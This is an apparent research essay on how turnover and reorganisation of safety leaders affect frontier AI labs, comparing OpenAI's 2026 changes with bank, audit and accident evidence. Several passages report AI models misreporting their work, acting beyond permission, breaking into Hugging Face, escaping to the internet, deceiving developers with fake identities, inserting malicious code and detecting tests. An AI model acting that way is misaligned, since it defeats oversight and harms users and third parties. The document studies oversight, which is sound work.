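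March then let members leave at random and replaced them with newcomers whose beliefs were no better than chance. Turnover lowered the average member's knowledge. More turnover made the code less accurate after 20 rounds if people adopted official beliefs slowly, but moderate turnover made it more accurate if they adopted them quickly. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, and improved the code only because their beliefs were different.

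Turnover mattered most when the world kept changing. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing each round. With no turnover, the code became more accurate for a while and then declined until it was no better than chance. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds several features of real organisations to the simulation, also finds that low levels of turnover help.

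A frontier lab has good reason to take this result seriously, because its models change constantly and new staff may quickly absorb the company's view of them. But at 10% turnover, about five people leave March's organisation each round and 45 stay. A leadership post has only one holder, so nobody stays when that person leaves. The simulation is therefore much better support for a steady flow of new people into a safety team than for a new head every nine months.

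In March's model, a member who is right where the organisational code is wrong is valuable only if the code changes before that member leaves. A safety leader who sees a risk that colleagues don't, and leaves after failing for eight months to convince them, takes away the knowledge the lab most needed.

The benefit also depends on whom the lab hires. March notes that turnover would help much less if the recruits already thought like the organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes David Robinson, who wrote after resigning from OpenAI that he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. He can speak only for the people he met, but if they were typical, turnover has harmed OpenAI while bringing in little of the outside knowledge that could make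 up for the harm.

### Scripted work and judgement

Evidence from real workplaces suggests that turnover does less harm where people follow set procedures. A new employee with good procedures to follow needs less of what the previous one knew. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) used 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. Stores with higher turnover tended to have lower profit margins and worse customer service, but the link was weaker where managers closely followed prescribed standards.

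*Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), a study of 30 divisions of one government agency, found that performance on tasks with detailed rules was best when turnover was moderate. This is close to March's result, although the divisions, unlike his simulation, could differ in many ways that the researchers did not observe.

Neither study was about leaders, and a shop assistant's job is very different from judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The average rate of turnover may also be the wrong thing to measure. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* notes that earlier research found no consistent link between that rate and performance. It proposes looking at how good the leavers were, how close together they left, which positions they held, and how capable the remaining staff and newcomers are.

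By those criteria, OpenAI's loss in the summer of 2026 looks worse than the number of departures suggests. The four safety and ethics leaders who left within about two months had worked at the company for a combined total of roughly 20 years. If they had left one at a time over four years, those still there could have helped brief the replacements for those who had left.

Evaluating frontier models involves both scripted work and judgement. Running the automated tests is mostly scripted, and a new head could take it over within weeks. But the scripts quickly become outdated, and they protect a lab from turnover only while they still fit the models. After Astra got a perfect score on the benchmark of known software flaws, someone who had seen earlier benchmarks fail would have been better able to work out what to test next.

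Rapid change also makes some experience worthless. Suppose that knowledge goes out of date at rate *D*, whoever holds the post. With no records to preserve it, the average becomes

*K* = *L* ÷ (*L* + *M* + *D*)

A safety leader can quickly learn how the current models behave, but that knowledge soon goes out of date. The reasons behind a lab's past decisions take longer to learn and stay relevant for longer. The rates in this table are invented to illustrate the contrast.

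| Kind of knowledge | *L* | *D* | Average tenure of nine months | Average tenure of three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How current models behave | 4 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Why the lab decided as it did | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

Keeping a leader for three years helps the lab understand its own decisions much better but adds little to what it knows about its latest models. Executives who argue that the technology moves too fast for long experience to matter are therefore partly right.

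Knowledge of past decisions can stay useful even though labs often rewrite their safety frameworks, because a rewrite is when staff most need to know what each rule was for. Without that knowledge, they may delete a rule that exists because of a near miss three years earlier. If old decisions did expire, and *D* for past decisions were 1, the two averages in the bottom row would fall to 0.30 and 0.43, and long tenure would matter less.

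### Two accidents with long histories

Investigators of industrial accidents have often had to reconstruct what an organisation once knew. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a blowdown drum, an old vessel that vented directly into the air, and the vapour caught fire. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called it the country's worst industrial accident since 1990 and blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies" at all levels of BP.

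The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the drum's history. Amoco, which owned the refinery before its merger with BP, had a written standard against installing new drums of this kind, but in 1997 it replaced the old drum with a similar one. Flammable vapour escaped from the drum several times in the decade before the explosion, yet managers did not replace it with something safer. The refinery's records therefore contained the rule, the exception to it and the warnings, but they did not prevent the accident.

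The Board found that the refinery had not properly assessed how changes in people, policies and organisation could affect safety. It recommended that the federal workplace regulator require companies to review such changes, including changes in staff experience. Turnover was one weakness among many, as the Board also criticised budget cuts, poor maintenance and operator fatigue. Nobody can tell whether a more stable group of managers would have replaced the drum.

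The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The shuttle's original design requirements did not allow for such debris strikes. But foam had come off on most earlier flights, and after each safe landing it seemed more like a maintenance problem than a danger. As staff changed, NASA passed on the mistaken belief that foam was harmless.

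That Board considered NASA's culture as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It did not blame a change of safety chief, but it did find losses of expertise. While Columbia was in orbit, an engineer estimated the damage using software they had little experience with. The contractor, Boeing, was then moving this work from California to Texas. The Board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where the director serves for at least eight years and staff record the reasoning behind every technical requirement. In the model's terms, the Navy had a low *M* and a high *r*.

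Accident reports are weak evidence about how much turnover matters in general, because investigators start from a disaster and look back for warnings. Refineries that never exploded probably had forgotten warnings in their files too. The reports are better evidence of how organizations forget. At Texas City and NASA, people could have looked up most of the relevant facts but had stopped treating them as signs of danger. A new head of safety at a lab could inherit the same problem if models had often behaved strangely in tests without doing any harm.

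### What Robinson took and what he left behind

Robinson's job at OpenAI was to turn what the safety team knew into documents, so he probably left more behind than most people do. The safety reports for the 12 launches he worked on still exist. But a successor can't learn from them everything an author remembers, such as what earlier drafts said, which tests the team dropped for lack of time, or which caveats colleagues argued over. How much of this OpenAI recorded elsewhere is not public.

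Few of Robinson's former colleagues can fill the gaps from memory. After three and a half years, he wrote, he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company." Growth alone could explain this. If OpenAI's whole staff had grown by 97% a year, as Zeki estimates for its technical workforce, it would have reached about eleven times its original size in that time. Even if nobody had left, only about 9% of his colleagues would have been there longer than he had.

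He also wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting that they rarely had the chance to consider big changes. He was talking about staffing and culture, but record-keeping probably suffers from the same pressure, since explaining the last release takes time away from the next. OpenAI's framework does require staff to write reports for the Safety Advisory Group, so the reasoning left out of those reports is most at risk of being lost.

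Losing this knowledge matters more at a company that works by trial and error, as Robinson says OpenAI does. Even if that approach is sound, people need to remember the failures so that the company doesn't repeat them. An engineer who arrives in 2027 can read METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, but to avoid a similar mistake, they would also need to know why experienced people had thought the model didn't need monitoring.

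Robinson's public essay preserves some of what he knows, though it cannot include confidential details. His successors may find it awkward to ask him for the rest because, unlike the former heads of Preparedness, he no longer works at OpenAI, and he publicly attacked its culture when he left. Even if he were willing to help, OpenAI's lawyers might not want staff to discuss unreleased models with him.

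## Whether moving safety staff into research teams weakens their authority

A lab can replace a safety leader without changing the post's authority. When Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the company still needed the officer's approval for its risk assessments. A reorganisation can also weaken a post even if everyone keeps their job, as some Google staff feared when the company planned to move about 90 people out of DeepMind. OpenAI changed both its safety leader and its structure in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety systems and the company merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese. The interim head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reports to Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen.

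### Four tests of authority

A safety leader has authority if they can change what the lab does with a model when the people building it disagree. Four questions help to establish whether a post carries it:

1. Does the leader see training results, test scores and incidents as early as the research managers do?
2. Does a release wait when the leader objects, and who can overrule the objection?
3. Can the leader take a concern to the board without going through the research managers?
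4. Can the people whose work the leader checks dismiss or reassign them, or set their pay?

Researchers who study banks judge the standing of risk officers in a similar way. A high score on one test doesn't make up for a low score on another. A veto is useless to a safety leader who hears about a problem after the launch, and research managers can take the veto away if they can move that leader to another job at short notice.

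### OpenAI's reasons for the merger

Chen's memo to staff, which WIRED obtained, gave speed as the main reason. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI trains and releases models faster than it used to.
2. A separate safety team tends to see each model late, when it is nearly ready to launch.
3. Problems that staff find late are expensive to fix, so managers are more tempted to accept them.
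4. Safety staff who take part in development find problems earlier.
5. Putting both groups under one manager is the way to get safety staff into development.

The release schedule supports the claim about speed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October. The point about cost is also sound. If a flaw takes six weeks to repair and staff find it ten weeks before the launch, the launch goes ahead on time. If they find it two weeks before, someone has to argue for a four-week delay. Finding flaws early therefore reduces how often a safety leader needs the power to delay a launch.

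*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, also supports starting early. It recommends doing risk management work before the final training run, partly because this makes the work less burdensome.

The last step is the weakest, because a separate safety team can also start early if the rules allow it. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documentation before a frontier training run continues would involve a safety team during training regardless of whom it reported to. A merger mainly adds informal contact, such as hearing about an odd result on the day it appears. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than Chen's memo implied.

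### The objections

Critics cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside research is less independent, and less able to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a short Substack commentary, also objects to the memo's reasoning, arguing that OpenAI identified speed as the problem and then reorganised the safety teams instead of slowing down.

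A reporting line can affect safety decisions even if nobody gives an improper order. A head of safety who has already asked their boss for two delays this year may hesitate to ask for a third, particularly if that boss has promised the chief executive a launch date. An interim head who hopes to keep the job permanently has even more reason to hesitate.

Glaese was already head of alignment, so she is not an obvious threat to safety work. But leadership posts at OpenAI change hands often, and her successor could be someone who has only ever built products and would inherit the same power over the safety teams.

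The safety teams were also less independent before July than critics tend to suggest. Sam Altman had given up direct oversight of safety in March, reportedly to Chen. If so, the teams already answered to the head of research, and the merger added a manager between them and Chen. The March change may have weakened them more, because it ended their direct access to the person who decides on releases. The Next Web counts the July merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

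The old structure didn't stop every doubtful release either. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 before the merger, and one of its safety researchers, Micah Carroll, noted publicly that the model could be misaligned in worrying ways when working as a coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the Hugging Face breach.

Another objection is that no single team sees every risk, which matters most for dangers that arise only in combination. Suppose one group finds that a model is slightly better at hacking than the last one, and another finds that it is slightly more likely to act without permission. Neither result looks alarming alone, but a model that hacks well and ignores limits is a much bigger problem than either group has found. Jain, as head of safety, would have to put the two results together.

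Much of the disagreement is about two probabilities: the chance that safety staff find a dangerous flaw in time, and the chance that the lab then holds the model back. Suppose a separate team finds 50% of such flaws and the lab acts on 80% of those, so that 40% of dangerous releases are stopped. A merged team might find 80% of the flaws. It would then stop 48% of dangerous releases if the lab acted on 60% of its findings, but only 32% if the lab acted on 40%. With these invented numbers, merging the teams stops more dangerous releases as long as the lab acts on more than half of the flaws its staff find.

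Google's plan to move staff out of DeepMind carried the opposite risk: more distance from the researchers, but fewer flaws found.

### The first months under one manager

OpenAI's safety staff were poorly informed in the summer of 2026, but not because of the merger. According to Fortune (2026), the company did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after it happened. No reporting line could have helped during that week, because the company did not yet know about the break-in.

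Detection had improved by the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company had expanded its monitoring because of the earlier breach, so the improvement is weak evidence for Chen's argument that safety staff learn more when they work inside research.

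The merged organisation also slowed some of OpenAI's work. On 7 August, four weeks after news of the merger, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August it had also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

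OpenAI paused while Anthropic, whose safety officer has more formal power, insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Critics of the merger would not have predicted this. But Anthropic may have been right about its own models, and OpenAI had a serious breach to respond to, which might make a company pause under almost any structure.

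Less is known about how Jain would fare in a serious dispute with her managers. The table compares her post with that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, assuming Kaplan is still in that role.

| Test | Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Works within the research organisation | Is also chief science officer |
| Delay | Can object, but the chief executive decides | Must approve the risk assessment jointly with the chief executive |
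| Route to the board | No publicly known right to go to the board directly | No publicly known separate channel, and the board normally learns of decisions afterwards |
| Protection from removal | None publicly known against her research managers | Little formal protection, but a co-founder with a share in the controlling votes |

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in combining safety with research, because its safety officer is himself a senior research executive.

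### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

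Jain explained the decision about eleven weeks after WIRED reported her appointment. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, she said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The two results are probably related, because a model that keeps going when a task gets difficult may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), describes OpenAI as having to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

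The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was costly for OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the company announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The decision is therefore good evidence that a risk function with a new leader, inside a research organisation, can still find a serious problem and see a planned launch cancelled.

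Several things probably made this easier for a new leader. Jain had led other safety teams at OpenAI, so she already knew the work. Researchers who were already there gave the warning. The model had done worse than its predecessor, and comparing two sets of results takes less experience than judging how dangerous an unfamiliar model is.

The timing fits Chen's case less well. If safety staff have an early role in development, they should rarely discover just before a launch that a model oversteps its permissions. But eleven weeks is a short time to change how a company trains its models, and some of the work on GPT-6.1 may have started before the merger.

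### How much one decision can prove

Public accounts do not show who made the decision. Jain explained it, but under OpenAI's framework the chief executive or a delegate has the final say. Senior executives already favoured caution. Altman had called for slower AI development earlier that month, and OpenAI published a policy statement quoting its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the need for "extreme caution". AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. It is therefore unclear whether Jain had to persuade her superiors.

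OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is weaker evidence that its safety leader had real authority if the executives wanted to be careful anyway. Suppose such executives would hold back a model this flawed 90% of the time if she had real authority and 70% of the time if she had none. An outsider who started out thinking the two were equally likely should now put the chance that she had real authority at 56%. If the executives had been eager to launch, and would have held back the model only 20% of the time if she had no authority, the same decision would raise that chance to 82%.

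The faults in GPT-6.1 were also bad for business. Few customers want an agent that misreports its own work or uses tools they haven't approved, so a product manager might have wanted to hold the model back too. A model that customers wanted but safety staff thought too dangerous to sell would be a harder test of the staff's authority.

GPT-6 Astra, with its Critical rating for hacking, came closer to that. Glaese told reporters that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them "without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company still released it, with extra safeguards and limits on who could use its strongest hacking tools. The risk function clearly affected the terms of the release, but that does not show whether it could have prevented it.

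On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had carried out attacks in simulations that nobody had asked for, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson describes some of these attacks, in which the model invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Either OpenAI's own tests missed this behaviour before the launch or the company accepted the risk.

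Outsiders also can't see the requests OpenAI turned down. The public would know about the same cancelled launch whether safety staff got the only delay they asked for in 2026, which would mean they have considerable power, or got one of ten, which would mean they have very little. A list of every recommendation to hold back a model, with its outcome, would be far more informative than another example of a model OpenAI held back.

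The delay was fairly short. OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Executives may find it much easier to agree to a few weeks' wait than to abandon a model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage, from research to employee use to public release. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI acknowledges that requiring stronger evidence slows releases. Like the evaluation that can block internal use, this review doesn't depend on a forceful safety leader, as long as executives can't waive it.

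Some of the controls don't need a senior person's agreement. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the monitoring system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. Employees can also flag incidents for possible public disclosure, and EconoTimes reports that disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. Staff can therefore go around their own managers on disclosure, but executives appoint the group's members, and the process doesn't let staff take a concern to the board.

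### Titles that outlast the team

Joshua Achiam's move in early 2026 shows how someone can stay at a lab but lose authority. As "chief futurist" he had a senior-sounding title and a subject to study, but he lost his team and, according to one account, a right to review products before launch. Nothing public suggests that the new role let him delay a release or take concerns to the board.

Jain started the job with "interim" in her title and two research executives above her, but in September she had staff, test results and a part in a decision that stopped a launch. Glaese's title expanded to include safety when she took over the safety teams. The Next Web reads this as a sign that OpenAI wants safety to remain a named priority, but the teams she gained are better evidence of her authority than her new title.

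An outsider judging a change of title would want to know how many people reported to the holder before and after it, which decisions needed the holder's agreement, and which test results the holder received without asking. Labs rarely publish any of this, so the number of staff who move elsewhere is often the best clue. In Achiam's case, the whole team moved. In a record of resignations, the loss would appear in July 2026, more than five months after OpenAI broke up the team.

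## What studies of risk, compliance and audit officers found

Frontier labs have had too few safety leaders, over too short a period, for anyone to measure how losing one affects a lab's safety. Banks and other listed companies have employed officers with similar duties for decades, and the companies' accounts, fines and losses are public, so researchers can study what happened to a company after such an officer left.

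Few researchers have directly studied the effects of turnover among risk, compliance and audit officers. The best studies of turnover cover heads of internal audit and chief financial officers. No published study appears to track whether losses or misconduct follow the departure of a chief risk officer or chief compliance officer, and research on information and security chiefs is mostly about who loses their job after a breach. The main evidence on bank risk officers is about how much standing they had in the bank.

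### Heads of internal audit

*The Impact of Chief Audit Executive Turnover in Taiwan* (Bills, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied Taiwanese companies that changed their head of internal audit. Their share prices tended to do worse than expected in the days around the announcement, whatever the reason for the change. Afterwards the companies were more likely to misstate their accounts, and their outside auditors charged them more. The accounting problems mostly lasted one period, but profitability stayed lower for two to five years.

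The five-year slump in profits is a reason for caution about blaming the departures. Losing the head of internal audit could easily lead to a year of worse accounts, but it is hard to see how it could hold down a company's profits for five. Some of these companies may already have been in decline, and may have been more likely to lose their audit heads for that reason.

*Do Chief Audit Executives Matter?* (Lobo, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) found a similar drop in the quality of accounts and internal controls at smaller listed companies in mainland China after the head of internal audit changed. The drop was larger when the new head had less financial expertise than the old one. It was also larger when the old head had left for personal reasons than when the company had transferred them to another job. One explanation is that a transferred head still works at the company and can answer questions.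 But companies also cite "personal reasons" when they don't want to give the real reason, so this group may include people who left after a dispute.

A vacancy, unlike a new appointment, may leave nobody to do the job. In *Does the Vacancy Time of the Chief Audit Executive Position Affect Corporate Earnings Management?*, Li, Zhao and Wang used board announcements from 2013 to 2023 to work out how long manufacturers listed in Shenzhen had gone without a head of internal audit. Companies with longer vacancies managed their earnings more, making profits look better through accounting choices or business decisions such as cutting useful spending just before the year's end. Weaker internal controls seemed to explain part of the link. The link was weaker at companies under closer outside scrutiny, such as state-owned firms and those with more press coverage or more institutional investors.

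A company that plans to overstate its profits also has a reason to leave the post empty. Li and colleagues used several statistical methods to try to rule this out, and the result held each time, but none can fully rule out a motive that nobody recorded.

Steady leadership also seems to help when the staff below keep changing. Many large American companies use internal audit as a training post and move people into management after a few years. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairmen, then compared companies' accounts. Companies that rotated their auditors had significantly lower reporting quality, but the difference was smaller where the function's leadership was consistent or the audit committee supervised it closely.

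Rotation reduces experience in the role and may also reduce independence. The Journal of Accountancy quotes the concern that an audit head near the end of a planned term may go easy on managers who could offer the next job. OpenAI's last three heads of Preparedness all moved to other work inside the company, so a future head could reasonably expect to do the same and might have similar reasons to go easy on managers.

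### Finance chiefs who died suddenly

The clearest evidence on whether an officer's departure causes problems comes from sudden deaths of chief financial officers, who are responsible for a company's accounts. A chief financial officer who resigns may have seen trouble coming, but a sudden death has little to do with the state of the company. If the accounts get worse after the death, the loss of the officer is probably the reason.

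McVay and Rabier (2025), in *How Resilient Are Firms' Financial Reporting Processes to the Sudden Loss of a CFO?*, found that the sudden death of a CFO doubled the chance of a late filing or a later correction to the accounts over the following year. If 10% of companies would otherwise have had one of these problems, 20% would have one after such a death. Sudden deaths of chief executives had no detectable effect on the accounts. A specialist function seems to depend more on the specialist who runs it than on the chief executive.

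The damage was greater at complex companies and smaller at those with strong internal controls and highly educated staff. Changes of finance chief that were less sudden had a much smaller effect, according to Rabier's own summary of the research. In the Foster School of Business interview *Financial Fallout*, McVay says retirements do very little harm because the company has time to prepare, and that finance chiefs in smaller companies often hold much of the institutional knowledge. So the doubling is a fair estimate for an unprepared company that loses someone overnight, but much too high for an orderly handover.

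The evidence on vacancies is mixed. In *CFO gaps*, Chen, Li and Lin (2022) found that about a third of American chief financial officers who left between 2004 and 2016 had no immediate successor, and that the post stayed empty for eight months on average. The quality of the accounts did not change significantly during the gap, but companies volunteered less information and analysts' forecasts got worse.

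The two jobs differ, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the Shenzhen result. When a finance chief leaves, other accountants still have to produce the accounts by a legal deadline, and outside auditors still check them. If nobody runs internal audit, the company can carry on with less checking. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is closer to internal audit in this respect, because a lab can build and sell a model without testing it unless its own rules or the law require the testing.

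### Compliance, security and the staff below the chief

Evidence on compliance chiefs is thinner. *SEC Cites Adviser Whose Founder and CCO Had Died* (Hedge Fund Law Report, 2025) describes an investment adviser whose founder, also its chief compliance officer, died in 2019. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the firm had not planned for the loss of key people. The firm brought in an outside compliance chief, but allegedly still had not fixed many of its faults when examiners returned in 2021. Filling the post was not enough, although some of the faults may have predated the vacancy.

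*To control or to compromise?* found that companies whose compliance chief ranked higher were more likely to break the American law against bribing foreign officials. The paper interprets promoting the compliance chief as a sign that compliance has become more accommodating. But companies that sell in countries where officials expect bribes need a senior compliance chief more and have more opportunities to break the law.

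SecurityWeek's *The CISO Carousel and Its Effect on Enterprise Cybersecurity* puts security chiefs' average tenure at 18 to 24 months and argues that large security projects can take longer than that, leaving gaps when the chief leaves. This is a practitioner's argument and does not measure the gaps. The closest measurement comes from *From Departure to Breach* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which found that companies with higher turnover among IT staff of all ranks were more likely to suffer data breaches, and that hiring new IT staff did not offset this.

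Accounting departments show a similar pattern. *Accounting staff turnover may lead to future financial reporting problems* (Richter, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,600 firms from 2008 to 2021 that used online résumés to track accountants' job changes. Replacing accountants predicted later misstatements and late filings, especially at firms with complicated accounts or in places where accountants were hard to find. The researchers attribute this to both the loss of experienced staff and the inexperience of their replacements.

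Departures from the middle ranks may matter most. *Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality* covers the résumés of over 65,000 American auditors. Audit offices with higher turnover were more likely to miss serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and the harm came mainly from losing people with four to eight years' experience, who do much of the difficult work and know the reasons behind the previous year's approach. The result held when the researchers used outside job opportunities, which can draw auditors away even from a well-run office, to better isolate the effect of turnover.

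### Bank risk officers before the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested hundreds of risk functions at about the same time. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the strength and independence of the risk functions at 72 of the largest listed American banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. The score reflected whether the bank had an officer responsible for risk across the company, how important that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk.

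The researchers compared these scores with tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the crisis, fewer bad loans and higher profits. The pattern also appeared from 1995 to 2010 when they compared each bank with itself in other years, which rules out fixed differences between banks, such as a permanently cautious culture, as the explanation.

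A bank might still take fewer risks and promote its risk officer because it has become more cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are partly true and very hard to separate. Their further tests suggest that changes in risk appetite cannot explain the whole result.

Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 apparently did not learn from it. They did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did afterwards, and had weaker ones over the following decade.

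The reporting line seems to matter too. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied 372 American banks, using information from the end of 2006 and results from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than other banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. A seat among the top executives, which only 49 of the banks gave their risk officer, mattered less. Most of the study's other measures of risk governance had no significant link with performance.

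Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives and risk officers want different things in a boom, when caution costs money. A strict risk officer may depress the share price for years. Consistent with this, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk functions earned their shareholders higher returns during the crisis but not in ordinary years.

Both studies describe banks that chose their own arrangements, so forcing a bank to copy those arrangements may achieve less. American law later required larger banks to have board risk committees, and the largest to have chief risk officers. Setting up a board risk committee does not seem to make a bank less risky on average. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* raises the possibility that some banks complied but treated the officers and committees as a nuisance.

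Whether an officer does any good may depend on how the company chooses them. Alzeban (2018), in *CEO involvement in selecting CAE, internal audit competency and independence*, used survey and other data on 307 British listed companies. A competent and independent internal audit function was associated with better accounts, but not where the chief executive had helped choose its head. According to *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, internal auditors improve the accounts only when they are both competent enough to understand them and independent enough to object.

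### Three banks that lost their risk staff

Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022 and formally left in October. A successor was in place around the start of 2023, and the bank failed on 10 March. It had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When it announced a loss on selling some of them, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

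The vacancy lasted about eight months and covered most of the period when interest rates were rising. In the month it began, the bank changed its risk model to assume that deposits would stay longer. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found the change poorly supported. A chief risk officer should challenge this sort of decision, because it reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk.

But Silicon Valley Bank's problems with interest-rate risk began before the vacancy. The bank had broken its own limits on and off since 2017, and it bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a risk officer. The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's directors and managers, and criticised its own supervisors for acting too slowly. A risk officer in the summer of 2022 might have kept the hedges that the bank removed that year. By then, though, preventing the losses would have meant persuading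 executives to give up profits they were counting on.

Credit Suisse lost risk staff over several years. The Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm that managed one family's fortune, could not cover its bets on a few shares. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. The firm reported in July 2021 that the bank's risk function had lost experienced people, partly through cost-cutting, and had replaced them with more junior staff.

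Those staff had seen Archegos exceed its limits and had spent months discussing whether to ask for more collateral, but nobody insisted. Experience probably matters here because a senior person is more willing to tell an important client no. According to a headline on *Chief risk officer*, a news page run by Risk.net, former executives saw gaps in the report's account and raised new questions about who was responsible. A board that commissions a report on its own bank may prefer a fairly comfortable explanation, such as a shortage of experienced staff.

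HBOS, a British bank, removed Paul Moore as head of group regulatory risk in late 2004. By his account, the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him for warning the board that the bank's sales culture was outpacing its controls. HBOS called it a reorganisation. The bank gave his duties to an executive from the sales side who had never run a risk function. KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, investigated in 2005 and did not support his allegations.

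Moore settled his claim and stayed quiet until 2009, after HBOS had nearly collapsed and Lloyds had taken it over. Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the financial regulator a day after Moore's evidence to Parliament became public. Moore's warnings were mainly about selling to ordinary customers, while most of the later losses came from lending to companies and from the overseas business, so the many people who concluded that HBOS would have survived if it had listened to him went too far.

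In 2013, a parliamentary commission found that successive group risk directors at HBOS lacked experience of risk work, had less influence than the business divisions, and knew their next promotion would be to another part of the bank. On this view, Moore's dismissal was one symptom of a risk function that was weak regardless of who ran it.

### Why cause is hard to establish

All three banks were in some trouble before or while they lost their risk staff. Officers leave companies whose problems they can see, and a reorganisation after bad results may remove a good officer along with everyone else. Rabier explains in an interview by Miller (2025) in *Research* that resignations and dismissals often coincide with other changes, which makes the officer's effect hard to isolate.

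An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies are in trouble, and that losing a risk officer has no effect on a company's losses. A troubled company has a 40% chance of losing its risk officer in a given year and a 20% chance of a large loss the following year. For a healthy company, the chances are 10% and 5%.

| | Troubled companies | Healthy companies | All |
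|---|---|---|---|
| Lose their officer | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Of these, later have a large loss | 16 | 4 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Keep their officer | 120 | 720 | 840 |
| Of these, later have a large loss | 24 | 36 | 60 (7.1%) |

A researcher who could not tell the troubled companies from the healthy ones would find that losing an officer raised the risk of a large loss by 75%.

Failures can also cause turnover, since companies often replace officers after them. Credit Suisse's chief risk officer left within weeks of the Archegos losses. Compliance Week's *All Chief Risk Officer articles* notes that New York Community Bancorp named a new chief risk officer and a new audit head while struggling with bad property loans. The University of Arkansas' *Chief Financial Officers of Earnings-Restatement Firms Experience Higher Turnover, Study Finds* describes the same pattern among finance chiefs whose companies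 had to correct their accounts.

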